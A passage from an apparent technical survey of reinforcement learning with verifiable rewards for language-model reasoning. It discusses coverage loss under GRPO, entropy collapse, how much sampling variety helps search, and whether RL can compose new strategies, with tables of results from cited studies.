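where $a(x)$ is the average of $\kappa(x,x')$ over all problems $x'$. The weight $k(1-p_x)^{k-1}$ is the slope of pass@k, which at $k=256$ is close to zero except on rarely solved problems. Pass@256 therefore falls if the updates that help the average problem hurt the rarely solved ones, however much the easier problems improve.

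Nguyen, La and colleagues (*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, 2025) tried to measure this in language models. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled four base-model answers to training problems and tracked how updates changed the probability of those answers when the problems were not in the current batch.

As training progressed, each update had a larger effect on other problems, and the updates increasingly lowered the probability of the base model's correct solutions. First-attempt accuracy kept improving, but after about 300 steps, average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's. Between pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to fall more when the probability of earlier correct solutions fell more.

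The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities partly measure the same forgetting. The log-probability of a particular text can also fall because the model now words the same method differently.

The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, sometimes reason by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the trained model gradually stopped using code even on Minerva, where code was more accurate. The table gives Minerva results in percentages.

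| Model | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 | 15.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

A method that worked on the training problems spread to problems where another method worked better, as we would expect if strategies interfere with each other. The switch in methods coincided with the fall in coverage. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, but the explanation is plausible and easy to test by prompting the trained model to write code again.

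GRPO's clipping rule doesn't prevent correct but rare solutions from disappearing, because it only limits changes to tokens in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the frequency of probability changes beyond the clipping range stayed roughly constant on the training batch but rose steadily on the answers they were tracking.

Fan and colleagues explain how a preference for one method could spread across related problems. They assume that the gradients for these problems point in similar directions and that an update helps the sampled method more than any other. Under those assumptions, training on one problem makes the sampled method more likely on related problems too, and makes the methods that the group missed less likely. If a related problem needs one of the missed methods, the model may stop solving it.

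In a toy experiment with categories of cat, training only on Persian lowered accuracy on Siamese. Accuracy fell faster when the two categories were more strongly linked, and also when the groups were larger. The effect of group size is hard to explain if the loss comes only from small groups missing rare answers.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports the most direct manipulation of interference, in models that have no answer key and instead reward themselves, for instance for agreeing with their own majority answer. Removing a direction of change shared by all problems prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This shows that links between problems can cause collapse. But a self-rewarding model can reinforce wrong answers, which an accurate checker prevents, so the result may not carry over to ordinary RLVR. The paper's theory also predicted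 individual outcomes no more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse.

### Zhou's account of missed samples

Zhou focuses on problems whose only correct solutions are rare. In Zhou's two-mode model, a share $w$ of the base model's answers to a problem is correct. If $w$ is small, most groups of eight sampled answers contain no correct one (92.3% of groups when $w$ is 1%).

While the model keeps missing the correct solution, updates on other problems continue to change the shared parameters, and no sampled success counteracts those changes. Groups of samples that are all wrong don't reinforce the wrong answers, so missing the solution removes a protection against interference but isn't a separate cause of loss.

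The model then assumes a threshold $\tau$. After training, the model always solves a problem if $w$ was at least $\tau$ and never solves it otherwise. Pass@k on the problem therefore changes by

$$+(1-w)^k \ \text{ if } w\ge\tau,\qquad -\left[1-(1-w)^k\right]\ \text{ if } w<\tau$$

If a problem with $w=0.01$ falls below the threshold, its chance of being solved within 256 attempts drops from 92% to zero. Zhou presents the threshold as an idealisation and doesn't derive it from GRPO. The formula describes what happens if training narrows the model to one kind of answer, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

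Zhou predicts where the losses should occur by sorting problems into four classes according to the base model's success rate:

- **Solved-easy:** above 60%.
- **Reachable:** from 10% to 60%.
- **Boundary:** below 10%, but with more than a 40% chance of success within 256 attempts, which means a success rate above about 0.2%.
- **Out of reach:** any lower rate.

Nearly all the losses should be in the boundary class. To test this, Zhou trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH for 1,000 updates and examined 3,000 held-out problems. Zhou used separate samples to classify the problems and to measure the loss, which is good practice because using the same samples for both would have guaranteed that the base model solved some of the problems.

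Zhou also tested a remedy called per-problem base anchoring. Before each problem is used for training, the frozen base model answers it eight times. If at least one answer is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO updates. Otherwise, it gets only a KL penalty meant to keep the model close to the base model. This protected about 70% of the training problems.

The table compares single runs. The first two columns of results are percentages on the Omni-MATH test set, where the base model scored 10.2 and 69.1. The last column is the change in pass@256 on boundary problems, in percentage points.

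| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Boundary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
| Random 70% of problems protected | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Protected problems left out | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Per-problem anchoring | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |
| Anchoring on labelled boundary problems only | 28.5 | 74.1 | +5 |

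Over three seeds, anchoring averaged 29.0% on the first attempt and 73.0% within 256 attempts, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for GRPO. Random protection did much less, which suggests that it matters which problems are protected. The early-stopped run reached the same first-attempt accuracy with a much smaller boundary loss, which is also consistent with overtraining as an explanation.

Some of Zhou's numbers are hard to accept as they stand, though. All eight scores for the base model and the first GRPO seed, on two benchmarks at one attempt and at 256, match those Yue and colleagues had already published to the first decimal place. The base model is the same, so its scores should be close, but the GRPO scores supposedly come from separate training runs of different lengths. Zhou describes every figure as a direct measurement, so the match needs an explanation.

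The counts of lost problems are also inconsistent. One table lists an average of 201 problems, labeled "all", that the base model solved and GRPO lost. Another lists 654 for the boundary class alone, drawn from the 3,000-problem study according to a caption. The 201 can't cover the same set, because one class can't have more lost problems than all classes combined, and Zhou doesn't identify another set. Neither figure is therefore a reliable measure of how many problems GRPO loses.

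The size of the boundary loss raises a similar doubt. If boundary problems made up even a fifth of the Omni-MATH test, a 39-point fall among them would lower overall pass@256 by about 8 points unless gains on other problems offset it. The actual fall was less than 1 point. The 3,000 problems may be a very different mix, but then the result is weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks.

It is also unclear what the anchor does. Zhou computes it as the average log-ratio between the trained and base models on sampled tokens. If the software differentiates that average directly, as the published algorithm suggests, the base model has no effect on the gradient, because its probabilities don't depend on the parameters being trained. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of the unnormalised version averages to zero. Anchoring would then have nearly the same effect as leaving the protected problems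 out, yet Zhou reports clearly better results for anchoring.

Missed samples can't explain every loss. In Chen Yang's test, ProRL lost an AIME problem that the base model solved about 11% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight samples would miss the solution only about 40% of the time. Zhou would class the problem as reachable, and losses of reachable problems should be uncommon.

### Easy problems or hard ones?

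Zhou's remedy stops ordinary training on hard problems. Nguyen and colleagues do almost the opposite, training only on problems the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, where it always chooses the most likely next token. Both report higher coverage than GRPO. With Nguyen and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@256 of 71.7% on Minerva, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 66.9% for the base model.

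In the softmax calculation, rare solutions shrink during updates on nearly solved problems, which is a reason to skip easy problems. Zhou's run without the protected problems suggests that updates on hard problems do harm too. When only one or two answers in a hard problem's group are correct, they get large advantages, so a few lucky samples can change the shared parameters a lot. But Zhou's random protection also reduced the loss, so some of the benefit may come from training on fewer problems.

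Nguyen and colleagues both selected problems and added a penalty for assigning low probability to the base model's own answers. The penalty alone could preserve coverage. Training one model on easy problems and another on hard ones, with the same number of updates and no penalty, would show which kind of problem reduces coverage more.

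## How does falling entropy affect exploration and search?

Training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one, and sampling many answers helps a user only if a good one is among them. Both depend on how varied the model's outputs are. In ordinary RLVR runs, token entropy, the usual measure of variety, falls steeply at the start and predicts accuracy well, but it is a poor guide to what the model can still learn or find by search.

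### Why token entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the change in entropy for a simplified model in which each token in each context has its own adjustable score. If token $a$ has probability $\pi(a)$ and advantage $A(a)$, a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the next-token entropy by about

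$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

When likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only one leads to the right answer. Entropy falls by about $0.036\,\eta$ if that token is the likely one, and rises by the same amount if it's the unlikely one.

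Training mostly resembles the first case, because the choices a pretrained model is confident about are usually good ones. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance started large and then shrank, but stayed positive. It was larger on easier problems, which fits the softmax calculation, where rare solutions lose probability mainly on nearly solved problems. A few tokens had a disproportionate effect, with the top 0.02% averaging a covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

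According to the abstract, the covariance and the entropy changes "matched exactly", but the experiment only shows two curves with similar shapes. The formula ignores shared parameters, so one shouldn't expect a much closer match. In a simulated task with eight problems, *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) predicted the entropy change over 300 steps to within 3% and found that top-p sampling during training also shifts entropy.

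### Four kinds of update

*EntroPIC* (2025) gives a simpler account, in which rewarded samples lower entropy and penalised samples raise it. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* that the effect also depends on how likely the sampled token was. They compare its probability with $C=\sum_j p_j^2$, the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $C$ is 0.54, so the first token counts as likely and the other two as unlikely.

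To test the effect of each kind of update, they trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems with only that kind switched on.

| Update | Effect on entropy | Result of training on this kind alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a likely token | Usually falls | Stable, but stops improving early |
| Reward an unlikely token | Rises | Collapses into increasingly random text |
| Penalise a likely token | Usually rises | Collapses into increasingly random text |
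| Penalise an unlikely token | Falls | Often improves early, then becomes repetitive or generic |

Rewarding an unlikely token can also raise the probability of other unlikely tokens that the model didn't sample. In the example, rewarding the 0.1 token with an advantage of 1 raises its probability by $0.134\,\eta$ and that of the 0.2 token by $0.048\,\eta$, while the probability of the 0.7 token falls by the sum of the two.

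If every token the model could sample had the same advantage, the updates' effects on entropy would cancel on average, to first order. Entropy falls in practice because high-probability tokens tend to be the ones that lead to success, as in the covariance formula. The four runs also show that higher entropy isn't valuable in itself, since both kinds of update that raise it ruined the model when used alone.

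### A law linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy $R$ on held-out problems followed token entropy $H$ closely throughout training:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The fit used mathematics and programming runs on 11 pretrained models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. None of these runs used an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve.

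At zero entropy, $e^H=1$, so the law implies that accuracy cannot exceed $b-a$. With made-up values of $a=0.15$ and $b=0.60$, accuracy is 32.7% at an entropy of 0.6, 43.4% at 0.1, and at most 45%. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy happened in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve relating accuracy to entropy, fitted to the first 36 training steps, predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. This helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it is a weaker test than it seems, because accuracy has usually almost levelled off by then. A good fit also doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, because both change quickly at first and then flatten, and a smooth curve will often fit two quantities that do this.

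Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a similar law from a model in which training shifts probability between a fixed set of strategies:

$$b-R\approx a_\kappa\,e^{H/\kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ describes how densely strategies cluster near the best one, and $\kappa=1$ gives the formula of Cui and colleagues. In Liu's model, entropy rises before it falls if the better strategies start with low probabilities. But $H$ is now entropy over strategies. Token entropy can rise while answers become less varied, so the derivation doesn't explain the fit to token entropy.

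Liu also proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any shift that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The paper's subtitle, *Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price*, is broader than this result. Liu gives a counterexample with three strategies, each the best for a different problem. Shifting probability to the third strategy makes no problem harder, because that strategy is nearly as good as the others on every problem. The analysis also uses a fixed set of strategies, so the model can't get better at carrying any of them out, as it presumably can in real training.

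### Did the law hold up?

The law describes ordinary runs well, but later experiments contradict the idea that a model can gain accuracy only by losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that kept token entropy near its starting level. The law predicts roughly constant accuracy in that case, but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

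Cui and colleagues themselves found similar evidence when they tested two ways of restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Both ended with higher average accuracy than plain GRPO, and one kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO's plateau. They limit the law to training without such measures and caution that it may not be universal even there.

Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance during training. The law predicts values near −1 for average accuracy.

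| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, is the more relevant measure for rare solutions. Higher entropy went with higher pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, but the relationship was at most moderate and did not hold on the other two tasks.

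Yu and colleagues found that one training method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH500 with greedy decoding. DAPO had the highest greedy score, 77.2%, but two other methods beat its pass@64 of 92.6% by one to two points. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse performance both when entropy collapses and when it grows too large. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that keeping entropy moderate isn't sufficient, since several methods that did so still performed much worse than the paper's own method.

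The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted curves of accuracy against computing power and found that larger batches and longer answers raised the level at which accuracy flattened out. Many smaller changes to its final recipe mainly affected how fast the model learned. The ceiling that Cui and colleagues calculated is therefore best read as a forecast for one recipe.

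### How concentration starves later training

Only groups with mixed results give GRPO a signal. With success rate $p$ and group size $G$, the expected share of such groups is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

In the earlier two-problem example, with groups of eight, training makes Problem A easy and lowers this share from 94% to 57%. Problem B becomes very hard, and its share falls from 15% to 0.4%, so the model needs about 250 groups, or 2,000 rollouts, to get one learning signal from it.

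In an extreme case, this can stop training. Yu and colleagues report a 7-billion-parameter run whose MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every group then contained only wrong answers, so most updates had no reward signal to correct the problem. The run used Clip-Cov, one of the methods that Cui and colleagues designed to prevent entropy collapse.

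Milder cases are harder to identify, but some evidence suggests that preserving variety early in training helps later. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adjusted clipping during training to control entropy. Its models earned less reward than the comparison runs at first but more later. At step 120, all methods had similar pass@1, but the entropy-controlled models had higher pass@32.

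Recovering the learning signal by sampling more answers from the same narrow distribution takes a lot of compute. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) compared larger GRPO groups with the same number of rollouts spread over several evolving system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each problem). The table gives success rates in percentages.

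| Training | HMMT | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| GRPO with groups of 15 | 50.5 | 39.2 |
| Three prompts, five rollouts each | 52.7 | 45.1 |

Some of this gain could come from better prompts rather than more varied ones, and the comparison doesn't count the effort of writing them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also found little benefit from larger groups. With the total number of rollouts fixed, groups of 8 to 32 gave almost the same learning curves. Permanently dropping problems once the model succeeded on at least 90% of attempts did raise final performance, probably because it freed rollouts for problems the model could still learn from.

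*Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) takes another approach, storing groups of earlier rollouts and adding some of them to new batches. At comparable training scores, the run with replay reached low entropy later than one that used more fresh rollouts. But the method stores only groups with mixed results, so replay can't help with a problem the model has never solved in training.

### When is variety useful for search?

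Suppose someone draws 64 answers to a problem and can submit only one. With a perfect checker, one correct answer among the 64 is enough, so the chance of success is pass@64. Best-of-n selection uses a scorer to choose among $n$ answers, and its success rate equals pass@n only if it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. Majority voting needs no checker, but it can succeed only if the correct answer is the most common.

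The table shows how much the choice matters. It assumes that each wrong answer has a probability of about 5%, and that the imperfect scorer passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, after which one of the passing answers is picked at random.

| Success rate per attempt | Perfect checker | Imperfect scorer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2% | 73% | 57% | under 1% |
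| 0.05% | 3% | 2% | under 1% |

Rare solutions barely help majority voting, however many samples it uses. They are valuable when a checker selects the answer, but its error rate must be well below the solution's frequency. At a success rate of 2%, about two-thirds of the answers that pass the imperfect scorer are correct. At 0.05%, only about one in twenty is. Proof-checking software therefore suits this kind of search very well, because it verifies each step of a formal proof. Tests for code work less well if they miss bugs.

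Without a checker, one could choose the answer the model gives the highest probability. RLVR seems to make this method less reliable. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap, which made probability a weaker indicator of correctness.

Variety among wrong answers still helps voting, as in the comparison of the Olmo models. A model can therefore lose rare correct solutions without getting worse at majority voting, and it can get worse at voting while its coverage stays the same.

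### Searching for the best result

Many search tasks have graded scores, such as the speed of a program or the quality of a packing of circles. The best score from many attempts depends on the spread of scores as well as their average. Suppose a trained model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, while the base model's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The trained model has the higher expected score on one attempt, but the base model has the higher expected best score with six or more. With 100 attempts, the expected best score is about 65 for the trained model and 75 for the base model. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) likewise recommends judging search algorithms against both the average and the spread of a model's ordinary results.

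Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train models for this kind of use. Their method, VPO, applies when a reward has several parts, such as the separate tests for a program. The model writes a set $S$ of three answers in one response, and each answer $y$ gets a list of scores $r(y)$. The algorithm draws random weights $w$ for the parts, finds the best answer under each draw, and averages the results:

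$$R(S)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y\in S} w\cdot r(y)\Big]$$

A set of answers with different strengths does well under more weightings than three copies of one answer. On mazes, two kinds of multi-step question answering, and tool use, VPO matched or beat the best single-score methods when the user keeps the best of $k$ answers, and its lead grew with $k$. When training asked for several answers but used one fixed weighting, variety soon stopped increasing.

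In programming, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with VPO and another with GRPO, using equal compute. The VPO model had higher pass@k on LiveCodeBench. They then ran both models in OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly asks a model to improve the best candidates found so far, and the VPO model solved problems that the GRPO model never solved within the budget. This is good evidence that the training method affects how well a model searches. It doesn't show whether GRPO made the model worse at evolutionary search than it was before training. That would require running the original model in the same test.

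TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), goes further and keeps training the model on the problem it is trying to solve. In the notation of *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), its objective for each starting point is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is now the score of one attempt and $\beta$ sets how much the best attempts count. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the average score, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the maximum. Suppose one model always scores 60, while another scores 50 in 99% of attempts and 100 in the rest. Ordinary training prefers the first, whose average is 60 against 50.5. At $\beta=0.2$, the objective prefers the second, by 77 to 60.

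It is still unclear whether such training beats sampling more. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that TTT-Discover used about 25,600 rollouts without a comparison against best-of-n at equal compute. In its own code-generation tests, which used plain GRPO and 320 rollouts, one or two training steps worked best and further training made results worse. It suggests that longer training may help only when good scores are rare. In practice, the choice could depend on how much compute each method needs. *PACEvolve++* (2026) notes that methods of this kind often generate 512 candidates per training step, so a single step can use more compute than an entire run of an efficient evolutionary search.

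## Can reinforcement learning reach solutions the base model could not?

Reinforcement learning can reach new solutions in controlled tasks, where some models trained with RLVR regularly solve problems that their base models failed to solve in a thousand attempts. They mostly do this by combining or shortening procedures that the base model could already carry out, and there is little evidence that RLVR produces strategies from scratch. The gains are smaller on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, and losses usually outweigh them.

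People debating this question mix up three claims. The weakest is that training turns solutions the base model produced occasionally into common ones. A stronger claim is that training improves or combines the base model's strategies until the model solves problems it practically never solved before. The strongest is that training produces strategies the base model didn't have at all.

Few people dispute the weakest claim. For instance, Du and colleagues' base model solved all 29 problems that seemed to become solvable after training. The stronger claims are harder to test because nobody knows exactly which strategies a huge pretraining corpus contains. The most informative experiments therefore use artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model learns beforehand.

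### Choosing between known strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model one or two strategies and then observed how RLVR affected them. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Evaluation problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result. Inversion problems give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number.

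Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. On an inversion problem, it has to carry an unknown $x$ through every operation and then solve an equation. Backward reasoning suits inversion problems because it starts from the result and undoes the operations one by one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. The solutions used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two. They then used GRPO to train each copy on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on these longer problems, as percentages.

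| Strategies taught | All problems, before RLVR | All problems, after | Evaluation, after | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

The models with one strategy stalled between 50% and 60%, while the model with both exceeded 95%. That model picked a strategy at random at first, but learned within about 40 training steps to match the strategy to the problem. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its supervised data.

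RLVR also made the models better at carrying out a strategy. The backward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. The models improved only when the RLVR problems were harder than the supervised ones. When RLVR used problems with two to five operations instead, the same backward-only model's overall accuracy on longer problems fell from 24.5% to 18.4%.

The model with both strategies kept both, unlike the models in earlier examples, which narrowed to one method. Even when 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, it used forward reasoning on about 90% of problems and backward reasoning on the rest, with near-perfect accuracy. A strategy can evidently survive RLVR if it is clearly the best for some of the training problems.

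The stalled models are weaker evidence about the limits of RLVR than they seem. Guessing among the 11 possible answers succeeds 9% of the time, and the one-strategy models did barely better on problems that didn't suit them, so RLVR had little to reinforce on those problems except lucky guesses. The runs were also short, at 500 to 1,000 steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training on hard problems would produce something new.

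### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case that RLVR can teach a model to combine skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or reversing the text, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They used supervised training to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The model then had to predict the output of nested calls, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without seeing the definitions.

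The second stage of training used some of the functions, and the tests used combinations of the others. Yuan and colleagues compared RLVR with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model and uses only the correct ones for supervised training. The table gives accuracy in percentages.

| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
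| Rejection fine-tuning on two nested functions | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RLVR on two nested functions | 64 | 27 |

RLVR on two-function problems also improved accuracy on problems with four and five functions, which never appeared in training. On five-function problems, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. In the mathematics results, by contrast, the starting model overtook the trained model as attempts increased. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, as in the results of Yue and colleagues.

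Training on easy combinations of functions can enable a model to solve harder ones. Suppose a model handles each link between two functions correctly 5% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It solves 5% of two-function problems, so 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one correct answer, and training can begin. A five-function problem has four links, so the model solves it about once in 160,000 attempts. If training on two-function problems raises the success rate per link to 80%, the model solves 41% of five-function problems, even though it never saw a correct answer to one during training.

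The errors changed in a way that fits this explanation. Before RLVR, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting. After RLVR on pairs of functions, none of them did, and the most common error was misapplying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown by supervised training solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RLVR on nested string functions, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. A model that had never learned basic Countdown failed completely, so the skill helped only when the model already knew the basics of the puzzle.

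RLVR may have partly restored an ability that Llama had before the supervised stage. Llama had presumably seen many nested function calls in pretraining, and the supervised stage then trained it only on single calls, which could explain why it ignored the nesting afterwards. RLVR still brought a practical gain, because without it the model would have needed thousands of attempts on the hardest problems.

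Other experiments give conflicting results on whether RLVR can start this process by itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of three to five arithmetic problems, where each answer feeds into the next. RLVR produced large gains if the supervised data had included two-part chains and none if it hadn't, even though the model could do each part separately. Ma and Anand report a similar result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* for programs built from 119 basic operations on grids. A handful of supervised examples that couldn't be reduced to something simpler was enough to teach the model to combine operations, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. RLVR maintained the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

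Differences in the starting model's success rate could explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part chains, which their starting model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more parts, where a model that had never chained anything would have produced few correct answers except by guessing. Adding two-part chains to the RLVR stage in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment would test this explanation. The explanation doesn't obviously account for Ma and Anand's result.

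The choice of training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RLVR on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69% but rarely helped on problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, since their own model trained on single functions failed in the same way. *OMEGA* also found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when problems required a different kind of strategy from the training problems.

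*Composition-RL* (2026) added pairs of mathematics problems to the training data, joined so that the answer to one appears in the other. On chains of three problems, average accuracy rose from 40% with ordinary RLVR to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter model. These are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable at combining problems, but not that they couldn't do it before.

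Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models trained with RLVR generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes throughout training.

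*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The paper suggests that the same applies to agents that use software tools, because they must use the result of each call to choose the next. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from the paper's findings, and tools add complications such as errors and long delays before any reward.

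### Procedures absent from pretraining

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) comes closest to showing a new strategy emerge, because the researchers controlled everything their model had seen. They trained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters and a fixed set of replacement rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The pretraining data applied one rule at a time.

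The RLVR task was to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems take too many tokens to solve one rule at a time, so a model can solve them only by merging steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of going through "bc". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, not on whether the merged steps were valid.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the easiest problems, which just fit within the limit. It solved 19% and 6% at the next two levels and none at the two hardest. Each level had only 16 problems, but the RLVR model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. Merged steps became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500. The model reused most of the merged steps on later problems.

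Rejection fine-tuning also produced merged steps, but many of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with wrong answers. Suppose a group of $G$ answers contains $n$ correct ones, and some feature, such as a particular merged step, appears in $k^+$ correct answers and $k^-$ wrong ones. GRPO's total push on the feature is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

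Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones. The fraction of correct answers with the step minus the fraction of wrong answers with it is $1/4-3/4=-1/2$, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers, including the one with the step, and makes the step more likely.

The token limit makes the base model look less capable than it was. The model had already learned every rule, and with more tokens it might have solved many of the hard problems by applying the rules one at a time. RLVR added a faster procedure built from those rules. The procedure was therefore not entirely new, but it strongly supports the claim that RLVR can combine known strategies into one the base model almost never uses.

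Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before GRPO, the model rarely produced valid compressed solutions in 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it found them within 16. It also applied the merged steps to new variables and to one type of simplification that training had never required.

In 2026, AI systems whose training included reinforcement learning solved open problems in mathematics. These results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems also depend on pretraining, supervised data and extensive search. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to give the model as it was before reinforcement learning the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

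### Does longer training help?

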